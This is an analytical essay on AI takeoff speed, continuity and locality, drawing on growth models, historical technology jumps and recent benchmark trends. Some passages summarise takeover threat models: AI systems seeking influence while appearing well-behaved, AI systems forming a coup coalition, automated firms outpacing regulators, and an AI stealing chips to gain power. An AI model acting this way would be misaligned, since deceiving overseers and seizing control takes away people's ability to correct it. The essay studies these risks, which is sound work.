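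This supports part of Kokotajlo's revised view, because the size of the initial lead matters less than the forces that renew it. But the high share of extreme outcomes comes mostly from intelligence explosions. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that better technology directly speeds up its own improvement. Another 80 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and 2 depended only on the loop between deployment and technology. That loop usually runs into a hardware shortage as deployment grows, after which reinvestment becomes the main driver.

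Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the draws should be positive, and every positive value makes the gaps widen. The totals for hundredfold gaps below are Sytsma's. The other figures are approximate and use this share to estimate how the runs divide.

| Outcome by year 20 | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Converging | 0 | 840 |
| Diverging, less than hundredfold | 560 | 570 |
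| Hundredfold gap or more | 1,942 | 82 |
| All runs | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Without an intelligence explosion, only about 5 percent of the runs reached a hundredfold gap, and more than half were converging. The 5 percent figure is a much better guide than the overall 51 percent to whether ordinary economic feedback would produce extreme dominance. Neither figure is a probability, though. The ranges for β and ρ run from no effect to a very strong one because there is no historical evidence about how much AI would learn from deployment or how much deployment would rise as a result.

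The upper limit on λx is also quite speculative. Sytsma starts from software efficiency that doubles every six months and supposes that automation makes progress four times as fast. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the broader economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite copying. These assumptions give a limit of about 0.5. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.2, and the share of positive draws would fall from 62 to 40 percent.

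The lower limit of −0.30 might be wrong in the other direction, making technology gaps close too slowly. It comes from estimates of how quickly research in general loses its value, with a central figure of 15 percent a year. Even at this limit, half of a gap remains after 2.3 years. That may be realistic for factories and expertise spread across a country, but it seems slow for AI methods, which rivals have sometimes reproduced within months.

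A widening gap can also be small. In the diverging runs where the gap stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's final income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. If the two had started with equal incomes, the leader would have grown about 1.3 percentage points a year faster, which is a significant economic advantage but hardly dominance.

However, a takeoff can become local long before one side is a hundred times richer. The model's gap is in income per person, so the gap needed for the leader to have more total income than the follower depends on population. A leader with a fifth of the two economies' combined population needs more than four times the follower's income per person. With 44 percent of the population, a 1.3-fold gap is enough. Even then, the takeoff is local only if the leading economy's AI is under unified control, because Sytsma models countries or blocs, not individual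 labs.

The model barely constrains takeoff speed. It tracks the differences between two economies, so the progress they share cancels out. The same gap could open while both economies take twenty years to get far beyond human research ability, or years after both have done so. In the runs with an intelligence explosion, a hundredfold income gap took about ten years to open on average, but in many of them takeoff itself might have lasted less than two years, with incomes diverging later as companies built factories and put the new AI to work. The runs without an explosion fit a slow takeoff more naturally, though the model doesn't require one.

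The model assumes continuity rather than deriving it, since its parameters stay constant and it has no sudden breakthroughs. Sytsma notes that a follower might catch up faster as the gap grows, because there is more to copy. The gap would then level off instead of growing without limit, though possibly with one side far ahead. The model also leaves out trade, which could spread the gains, and assumes that AI does what its owners want.

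### AI services and automated companies

Several descriptions of a smooth, slow, global takeoff explain why copying and trade might prevent a lasting leader. In Drexler's 2019 account of comprehensive AI services, developers build many systems for limited tasks, such as designing circuits, proving theorems or testing software. Together, these services could do any task people wanted, including developing new services. AI would still improve AI, but through many separate research tools, much as engineers already use computers to design better computers.

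Specialized services are easier to spread among owners than a single self-improving system. A company with the best chip-design service can sell it to a company with the best testing service. In Sytsma's model, this trade would make it easier for the follower to catch up. It would also give firms a reason to reveal more of what their AI can do, because they can't sell services customers know nothing about.

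However, Drexler's argument is mainly about the structure of AI, and a takeoff with that structure could still be fast or local. One company could own all the important services and keep the best versions for its own research. The services could also speed up research enormously once they covered every part of it. And a general system might do the work of many specialized ones at lower cost, so customers would buy fewer separate services. The case for a slow, global takeoff therefore depends on many firms having useful strengths and on some research tasks remaining hard to speed up.

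In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a darker version of such an economy, which he called the Production Web. Companies first use AI to automate individual jobs, then management. Those that still wait for human managers to approve decisions lose business to faster competitors. Eventually, automated companies mostly trade machines, materials and computing services with one another. People own shares and may become very rich, but they understand less and less of what the economy is doing.

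In Critch's story, the system these companies form serves production instead of human needs and gradually uses up resources that people need to survive. This can happen without any company dominating the others or setting out to harm anyone. By the time the danger is obvious, the companies are too fast and too entangled for regulators to stop. People can therefore lose control even in a global takeoff.

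Critch's story requires competition to be stronger than the people who could restrain it. Shareholders can replace directors, and governments can tax companies, ban products or close factories. These powers would be weaker if a country that used them lost business to one that didn't, or if officials relied on the same automated companies for advice. In a slow takeoff, people have more time to notice the problem and agree on rules, though the economy also has longer to become dependent on automation.

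Christiano told two related stories in 2019. In the first, people train AI on goals that are easy to measure. They might want less crime but reward a system for reducing reported crimes, or want to understand the world but reward it for being persuasive. At first the difference is small, and AI makes life better. As AI does more of the work of running society, its measurable goals increasingly determine what happens, and people lose the ability to steer toward what they actually want.

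In Christiano's second story, training produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while good behavior gets them more responsibility. Eventually a war, a natural disaster or some other shock causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people can't regain control because they depend on the failing systems. Capability can grow smoothly throughout, even though people lose control suddenly.

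By the time of his review, Kokotajlo thought a version of this second story was the most plausible route to disaster. He imagined powerful AI systems joining together to overthrow the existing order, as a coalition of people might in a coup. Such a coup would change the takeoff's locality as well as who is in control. A thousand companies might own the systems while they grow, but if the systems then acted as one coalition with most of the world's capability, the takeoff would become local even though no company had ever led. It would stay global if the systems kept pursuing separate goals.

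### Slow adoption

In the stories about automated companies, AI eventually does most of the economy's work, though how long this takes is a separate question. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. This is their median expectation, and they reject scenarios with a fast takeoff.

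They distinguish four steps by which a better method comes to affect society. Researchers invent the method, such as a language model. Companies develop products that use it. People and firms then decide whether to adopt those products, and the technology diffuses as organizations, laws and habits change around it. Each step can take much longer than the one before. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic system in a month but spend years changing who is responsible for a diagnosis and how it trains its doctors.

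Narayanan used the electrification of factories as an analogy in slides for a World Bank conference. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor did little by itself. The large gains came when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors, which required new buildings, new skills and a new way of organizing work. Narayanan also contrasted how many people use a technology with how much they use it. In figures from the early years of generative AI, about 40 percent of American adults used it, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

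This is a good reason to expect the economy to change slowly, but a takeoff is a rise in AI's research ability. A lab could go from human-level AI researchers to far better ones before hospitals had settled questions of liability. Slow adoption would slow the takeoff itself only if AI needs experience in the outside world to become a better researcher.

Narayanan argues that it does need such experience. He suggests that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Companies therefore have to release a product cautiously, learn from its mistakes and expand its use, as they have done over decades with self-driving cars. They can't perfect it in the lab first. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this process with *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence emerges inside a relatively isolated lab.

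The disagreement is partly about which kinds of work are like driving. A self-driving car has to deal with rare events on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, whereas a program that makes training more efficient can be tested thousands of times inside a data center without affecting anyone. If the improvements that matter for research can mostly be tested this way, slow adoption won't slow a takeoff much. If they also require good judgment about open-ended problems, or experiments in laboratories and factories, slow adoption might delay a takeoff considerably.

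Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold a view that is easier to reconcile with rapid research progress. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they expect human and organizational change to determine how fast society is transformed. For example, AI might find new drugs very quickly while clinical trials continue to take years. They think trials could be shortened, and want researchers to ask how much of the testing computers could do and how regulators might work faster.

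They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. A continued gap would favor a slow takeoff, since choosing what to study is part of research. If the gap closed, their view of society could still be right, but the takeoff might be over long before most organizations had adjusted to it.

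They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is more directly relevant to locality. If many companies can use nearly the best AI, the leader has only a small advantage in quality, although it could still own most of the chips.

If AI improves mainly through use (learning by doing), slow adoption limits everyone's progress, but whoever has the most customers learns the most. In Sytsma's model this is a high β, which tends to widen the gaps. So Narayanan's reason for expecting a slow takeoff may also be a reason to expect a local one, unless rivals can quickly copy what the leader learns or get similar experience from their own customers.

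### Moving from one combination to the other

Sytsma's two cases show roughly how much would have to change to turn convergence into divergence, or the reverse. The table below applies his condition for scarce hardware, changing one parameter at a time.

| What changes | "Stable gap" starts to widen if | "Development flywheel" starts to close if |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from deployment (β) | It rises from 0.2 to above 0.3 | It falls from 0.9 to below 0.2 |
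| Reinvestment in hardware (μ) | It rises from 0.05 to above 0.064 | It falls from 0.1 to below 0.036 |
| Half-life of the technology gap | It rises from 4.6 years to above 6.9 years | It falls from 3.5 years to below 9 months |
| Half-life of the hardware gap | It rises from 4.6 years to above 5.9 years | It falls from 3.5 years to below 15 months |

A world like the "stable gap" is quite close to one in which the gap widens. If the leader put about 30 percent more of its extra income into hardware, the gap would start to widen, though at first very slowly. More plentiful chips could have the same effect, because the leader could then deploy as much AI as its technology justified. The "development flywheel" is much harder to reverse. Faster copying could reverse it by itself, but only if it closed half of the technology gap in less than nine months.

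Several smaller changes could work together. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income per person is five times the follower's. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder to turn income into data centers. In its strong form, it cuts β and μ by 30 percent and makes catch-up in technology and hardware faster. Applied to the "development flywheel", this changes the comparison from 0.09 against 0.02 to about 0.044 against 0.042. The gap still widens, but it would grow very little in 20 years.

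Among runs without an intelligence explosion that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, strong denial prevented the gap in 93 percent, medium denial in 68 percent and weak denial in 30 percent. Among those with an intelligence explosion, even strong denial prevented the gap in only about 12 percent and otherwise delayed it by little more than a year on average. Acting earlier raised that 12 percent to only about a quarter.

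Another policy limits how widely the leader can sell its AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. Even without an intelligence explosion, this prevented at most 19 percent of the hundredfold gaps. It reduces what the leader learns from deployment, but the leader can still spend its income on hardware at home.

These results assume that the follower can impose the policies. A country with a fifth of the leader's income per person might not be able to restrict the leader's chip supply unless it or its allies controlled an essential part of that supply, such as the machines that print chips. It would also have to withstand retaliation. The leader could use the same kind of policy against the follower, which would make a lasting lead more likely.

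The leading economy's government can also change the outcome. If it required the leading lab to license its methods or give rivals access to its models, rivals would copy the lab faster and the takeoff would be more likely to stay global. Merging the largest labs would have the opposite effect. In a slow takeoff, competition authorities would have years to prevent such a merger, unless their own government was arranging it.

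## Historical evidence on jumps and the four combinations that contain one

Growth models mostly assume smooth progress, so they help little in judging how likely a jump is. The best evidence comes from other technologies. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs, and looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

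### How often past technologies jumped

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers started by collecting about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, so these trends aren't a random sample. They gathered the suggestions partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a bounty. They then searched for data on related measures and calculated how many years early each new record came. When progress seemed to have sped up, they adopted the faster rate as the new trend only after two surprising records in a row, so a lasting change in the growth rate could first register as one or two jumps.

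They found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, including 39 worth at least a hundred. Many of these were in sparse or erratic data, which made the next record hard to predict. Only 20 clearly broke from an established trend, and 14 of those were worth at least a hundred years. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

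| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 | Pyramids reached 146.5 meters within about a century, then nobody built higher for nearly 4,000 years |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | About 40 years passed before anyone built a larger ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 | The cable failed after about a month |
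| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 | Telegraph service across the Atlantic became permanent |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | About 230 | The record stood until 1942 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 | The record rose by about two thirds in 19 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | About 130 | The record rose by about a third in 50 years |
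| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | The Soviet Union had a bomb four years later |
| Soviet R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | The United States first launched its own intercontinental missile the same year |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | About 140 | Related materials raised the record from about 90 to about 125 kelvin by 1988 |

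In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a clear jump of a hundred years or more, but such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in these trends. The 14 percent figure is more relevant to takeoff because the question is whether AI will cross a particular stretch of progress in a jump, not whether it will jump in a given year.

Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound, though how loose is hard to say. But Grace ended the project thinking that large jumps were more common than she had expected, partly because the team kept finding them in places where it hadn't been looking. The 14 percent figure also leaves out jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and including them would raise it somewhat. Since some of these corrections lower the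 estimate and others raise it, about one in ten seems a reasonable starting point for a jumpy takeoff, before considering anything specific to AI.

AI is already advancing quickly, so a given improvement amounts to fewer years of progress than it would in a slower field. The George Washington Bridge less than doubled the record span, but that was about 130 years of progress at the previous rate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as it has recently, a sudden doubling is less than four months of progress. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no ten-year jumps. Even AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

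Whether a jump appears also depends heavily on what is measured. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found the most jumps in features of products, such as the size of a ship, at 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7 for everything else. Few people were trying to build the largest ship, which may be why one determined engineer could get so far ahead.

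### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. This jump was about eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the earlier rate of two doublings per thousand years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

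The jump was so large mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so almost any working nuclear bomb would have been far ahead of the trend. The effort to build one was also enormous. Physicists mostly came to think a bomb was plausible from about 1939, and according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States then spent roughly 1 percent of a year's GDP on it over a few years.

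The early nuclear bombs were not a cheap way to buy explosive power. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. With development included, the nuclear figure rises to about $111,000. The comparison favors TNT because it leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb, but there is still no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. By the end of its 1946 tests, the United States had built nine nuclear bombs and exploded five of them.

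The American monopoly lasted until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Hiroshima had shown that such a weapon was possible, and Soviet spies had supplied part of the design. The United States had few bombs in the first years and was unwilling to start another war to stop the Soviet program. The American lead also didn't compound, because having a bomb doesn't help a country build more of them.

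AI differs from the bomb in that better AI helps to build better AI. A secret kept as long as the bomb's would also outlast any fast takeoff, but not a slow one that took ten years. So the nuclear case is weak evidence against a jumpy, fast, local takeoff, and much stronger evidence against a jumpy, slow, local one.

### What could cause a jump in AI

AI might lack one component that the rest needs to be of much use. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this a case of "missing gears" and gives brain emulation as a likely example. When the last component arrives, years of earlier improvements take effect at once. Airplanes overtook ships in roughly this way. They got faster every year after 1903, but couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then, they were about four times as fast as the best liners.

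Someone who had followed the speed and range of airplanes could have predicted this jump, and Grace makes the same point about missiles. But an airplane that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic was no use for crossing it, whereas AI that can do half of a researcher's tasks already speeds up research. AI could jump in this way only if the missing component mattered far more than everything AI can already do.

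A jump could also happen if very few breakthroughs remain. Suppose the takeoff would take 20 years on the existing trend. If it required two equally large breakthroughs, each would be worth ten years of progress and count as a jump, whereas with twenty, each would be worth one year and the takeoff would be smooth. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts three major paradigms and perhaps thirty sizable breakthroughs in AI so far, and classes up to two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs as "few". But "few" includes zero, and if current methods need only more computing power and small improvements, no breakthrough is left to cause a jump.

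Finally, a new method might arrive during a hardware overhang, letting its owner fill existing data centers with copies of the AI within days. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out that copying alone doesn't cause a jump. Developers can easily copy nearly all software, but a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse and already runs on the same machines. Spare hardware therefore only amplifies a jump in the quality of AI.

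A smooth graph might not give warning of any of this. Researchers can extrapolate perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that nobody can tell in advance what perplexity corresponds to a given level of skill at chess, let alone to the ability to kill everyone. This is a good reason to measure research ability directly, though it doesn't show that research ability will jump.

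The main reply to all these arguments is that competing developers take large, easy gains early. If adding hardware gave outsized improvements, for example, they would have added it well before AI approached human level. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard and find many small improvements. Explosive power per dollar mattered more than power per kilogram, and only power per kilogram clearly jumped. AI companies now spend enormous sums on making AI better at research, so by this argument research ability is unlikely to jump.

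But competition can only remove gains that someone knows how to look for. A few years before the atomic bomb, even most physicists didn't think it was possible, so nobody had considered and rejected investing in it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) gives everyday examples of valuable ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat, but concedes that such cases are rare when a lot of money is at stake.

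Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, adds that even a simple idea can take people a long time to find. He cites causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. But if many labs have AI that can search for missing ideas, they may find the important ones sooner and closer together, and several labs may find the same idea at about the same time.

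### Jumpy, fast, local: one self-improving system

In Yudkowsky's classic scenario, a single AI improves its own software, becomes better at improving it, and soon far surpasses the rest of the world. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which argues against this scenario, describes it as a jump from the capability of one human to that of a civilization within days or hours.

Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reaction. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the comparison is about a pile of uranium changing from nearly inert to extremely reactive, not about the power of nuclear weapons. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly less than one other to split, and grows exponentially if each causes slightly more than one. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes leads on average to 0.9 further improvements, its programmers get a total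 of ten for each one they make themselves. If each leads to 1.1, the process continues without them.

This feedback explains why the takeoff would be fast, but not why it would contain a jump. A lab's AI could cross the threshold and still improve in many small steps. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the jump comes from the discovery that lets one system pull ahead of the others.

Byrnes offers a current version that doesn't depend on self-improvement. He thinks human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm, which runs throughout the brain's cortex and which nobody yet understands. His evidence is that the cortex has a roughly uniform structure, that the instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and that the same brain that evolved on the savannah could invent computers and rockets. Language models, he argues, rely mostly on imitating human text and will never do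 everything this algorithm can. Once someone finds it, the steps would be as follows:

- A small team gets the new kind of AI to do something impressive. Until then it has attracted little attention, because language models are more useful.
- The team needs at most about 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Thirty people could do this in a year.
- Training takes perhaps a couple of weeks on something like one gaming graphics card, so the team needs no investors and no large data center.
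- The AI can learn any job by itself, so nobody has to adapt it to each one. With more chips, it can run as a huge number of fast copies that share what they learn.

Byrnes expects the whole sequence to take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run might pass every milestone within a week. He thinks the AI could well become superintelligent before its developers finish testing it, let alone sell it.

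None of the ten large jumps in the table is a good precedent for a small team that outgrows the world. The nearest parallel is the Manhattan Project, in which one secret program produced a huge jump and kept its monopoly for four years, but it cost roughly 1 percent of a year's GDP and employed much of an industry.

The best objection to counting Byrnes's scenario as a jump is that existing AI may be too close behind. Suppose the new method produces superintelligence next year, but language models would have got there in three years. The discovery then amounts to two years of progress, however strange the new AI is. The scenario counts as a jump only if language models would take at least ten years longer or never get there. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes said he supposed he would have been surprised by how much language models can now do,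 but still thought they would never match the brain in some respects. As language models take over more of AI research, it becomes harder to argue that those respects are the ones that matter.

A separate objection to locality is that the first project to make a jump may not be far ahead. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes that a jump leaves one project in the lead, because one project presumably gets there first. But several crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919, and the first American intercontinental missile flew in the same year as the Soviet one. When a jump comes from crossing a threshold that many projects are approaching, the winner's lead may be only months. That could still be enough for locality in a takeoff lasting weeks, but probably not in one lasting a year and a half.

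### Jumpy, fast, global: the Flash Economy

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a Flash Economy that forms in about a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, wants people to use its new digital currency, so it releases open-source software that can negotiate deals in ordinary language. Anyone can use the software to build an automated organization that finds profitable deals and takes a share of the gains.

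By day 60 there are dozens of these organizations. They buy computing power to improve their bargaining, and many start their own AI research programs. By day 90 many can predict and influence human institutions very reliably, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They then hire builders, buy mines and design robots. People receive free houses and food, and most are delighted, so governments are slow to object.

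In the second year, three of the organizations begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five others a day until its resources run out. The three divide the planet between them to avoid a war. By the time people realize that the new economy is using up the land, water and air they need, they can't stop it.

The released software spreads the advance before anyone can monopolize it. The takeoff is jumpy if that software is already ten years ahead of the trend on the first day, and smooth, fast and global if most of the progress comes from the organizations' later research. Critch doesn't describe the earlier trend or take a position on exactly how fast such an economy could grow.

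A leak could have the same effect as a deliberate release. Byrnes estimates that once people knew how to build the brain-like AI he describes, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train it, because it would need so little computing power. The discovery would thus lead to a local takeoff if its finders kept it secret, but might lead to a global one if they published it. Byrnes also notes that researchers looking for alternatives to language models tend to publish their work.

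High-temperature superconductors are the closest historical parallel. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that became superconducting at around 30 kelvin, near the limit that theory had seemed to set. Others then tried similar materials, and the following year one worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to about 140 years of progress at the previous rate. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. No laboratory gained a lasting lead, because the recipe was public. The parallel with AI may be limited, however, because a better superconductor doesn't help much in finding the next one, so no laboratory could turn a few weeks' lead into a much larger one.

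The strongest objection to this combination rests on that difference. When growth is extremely fast, even a short delay in copying produces a dominant leader. In Critch's scenario, the number of factories grows sixfold a day while resources last. An organization with a one-day lead would have six times as many as each of the other two, or three times as many as both together, and the takeoff would be local. The takeoff in the scenario stays global only because the leader agrees to share the planet while the others are still close behind. Byrnes likewise expects power to lead to more power, since the first AI to steal some chips could use them to steal more.

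The objection is weaker if growth depends on chips that already have many owners. A published method would reach everyone within days, and no one's share could grow much until someone built new factories or seized other people's computers. A jumpy, fast, global takeoff is therefore most plausible if the method spreads immediately and most of the takeoff happens on existing hardware.

### Jumpy, slow, local: a secret that lasts for years

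No published scenario clearly describes this combination, so this example is invented. A lab with 5 percent of the world's AI chips discovers a training method that makes each chip ten times as productive in research, and it keeps the method secret. Output per chip had been growing by 25 percent a year, so the discovery equals about ten years of progress at that rate. But the most important experiments now need larger models and new kinds of chips, which take years to build, so the takeoff lasts a decade.

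At first, the lab does about half as much research as everyone else combined. Suppose its profits let it increase its stock of chips 20 percent a year faster than its rivals. After about three and a half years, it owns a little over 9 percent of the world's chips and overtakes its rivals' combined research. After ten years, it does more than three times as much research as they do. But if the method leaks just before the ten years are up, the lab loses its advantage per chip and does only about a third as much as everyone else. It would need about 16 years from the start to own more than half of the chips and no longer depend on keeping the method secret.

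A project could also make the takeoff slow on purpose by pausing after a leap to test its AI and make it safer. Byrnes thinks this would require excellent secrecy and a very large lead. He expects a pause could gain months, not years, so it probably wouldn't turn a fast takeoff into a slow one unless governments also restrained the project's rivals.

Some historical jumps went unmatched for decades. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, set an altitude record that stood for 24 years. The German military apparently dismantled the guns and never handed one over to the Allies, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

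But these records lasted mostly because nobody wanted to beat them. The Paris Gun was inaccurate, fired a small shell and wore out its barrel quickly. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. AI that was ten years ahead of its rivals would be very valuable, and competitors would try to copy it in every way they could. The atomic bomb is a better guide to how long a valuable secret lasts, and that secret lasted four years despite wartime security. A lab would also have to make money from its discovery without revealing how it worked, even as former employees joined its competitors.

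A jump followed by a slow, local takeoff is the hardest of the four combinations to sustain, because the leader has to keep its discovery secret until it has enough chips and factories to stay ahead without secrecy. A government could make this more likely by isolating the researchers and buying chips on a huge scale, as the United States did with uranium during the Second World War. Even then, it would have to stay ahead for years after its rivals had realized what they were missing.

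### Jumpy, slow, global: a shared breakthrough and years of building

Critch's Production Web comes closest to this combination, because the automation of companies begins when researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language and planning. But Critch doesn't say how large this advance is. If other researchers were about to find something similar, the story would be smooth, slow and global, as its later stages already seem to be.

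A clearer example has to be invented. Suppose a university publishes a learning method that gives AI the research judgment it would otherwise have taken fifteen years to acquire. Within a year, labs in a dozen countries are using it. Their AI is as good as human researchers at nearly everything, but going much further requires five new generations of chips, each of which takes two years to design and manufacture. The labs all buy from the same few suppliers and wait for the same factories, so none gets far ahead during the ten-year takeoff.

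The George Washington Bridge is a fairly good parallel. Its designers relied on a new theory which implied that a long suspension bridge could be much thinner than usual and do without the usual stiffening trusses. Its main span was nearly twice the previous record. Bridges can't be kept secret, and engineers elsewhere soon used the same ideas. But each bridge took years to build, and one of the thinnest, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, collapsed in 1940. Fifty years after the jump, the record had risen by only about a third, and the longest span was in England.

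The strongest objection is that jumps tend to come with faster growth. AI Impacts found jumps in 20 of its 38 trends, and in 14 of those 20, at least one jump coincided with a sharp change in the rate of progress. For superconductors, the rate rose from 0.4 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the method makes some overlap likely, since a faster trend can register as a jump when it begins. But there is reason to expect the same in AI, because the leap would give every lab better researchers, who would look for ways to get by with fewer experiments, use existing chips more efficiently and build factories faster.

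So the slow stage needs a bottleneck that better researchers can't quickly remove, such as chip manufacturing or regulations that many countries adopt together. This condition is demanding, but a jumpy, slow, global takeoff is considerably more plausible than its local counterpart, which requires a breakthrough to stay secret for a decade.

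## Measurements of current AI progress on the three dimensions

As of December 2026, the takeoff has probably not begun. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, far from nearly all of it. Current measurements therefore describe the period before a takeoff. They can show whether progress follows a trend, whether AI already speeds up research, and how far apart the leading projects are. Any of these could change once AI does most of the research.

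### Continuity: single tests and combined indices

A single test can make AI progress look very sudden. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test of small, game-like environments. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

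This doesn't require a jump in capability. Suppose solving an environment takes 20 correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 79 percent of the time solves fewer than 1 percent of environments, while one that gets each move right 98 percent of the time solves about two thirds. Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve for similar reasons. If the odds of success start at 1 to 99 and double every month, the score rises from 1 to 72 percent in eight months. It gains one point in the first month and 17 in the seventh, even though the odds double in both.

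Both setups used the same model, so the model can't explain the 30-point gap between them. The test was also only eight months old, so it had no long trend from which to calculate years of progress.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that models tend to max out a test within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, so analysts can compare models released years apart. Epoch AI fits straight lines to the record-setting scores on this index. On these lines, the record rose by 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and has risen by 14 points a year since.

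That is a change in the rate of progress, which doesn't count as a jump under the ten-year convention. The largest single step was also small by that standard. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, beat the previous record by 6.6 points, a little over a year of progress at the earlier rate. That record was less than three months old, so the advance came about ten months early. At the current rate, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, almost four times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026.

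Newer models have stayed close to Epoch's line, which was fitted to models released up to June. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. The line reaches that score in late September.

However, the straightness of the line may not mean much. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis. Every degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but nobody knows whether a one-point gain near 160 on a capability index is as large an improvement as one near 130. A steady rise in the index could therefore hide a leap in research ability. This is a good reason to distrust small bends in the curve, but a weaker reason to expect a hidden ten-year leap, because a leap that large would probably have pushed many test scores well off their trends.

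A better measure for this purpose would test research ability directly. METR comes closer by measuring the length of the tasks that AI can complete, but its original tasks became too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The test could therefore easily have missed a jump of several months.

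METR's November trend analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In an April report on whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI likewise warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with hard-to-check answers as in programming and mathematics.

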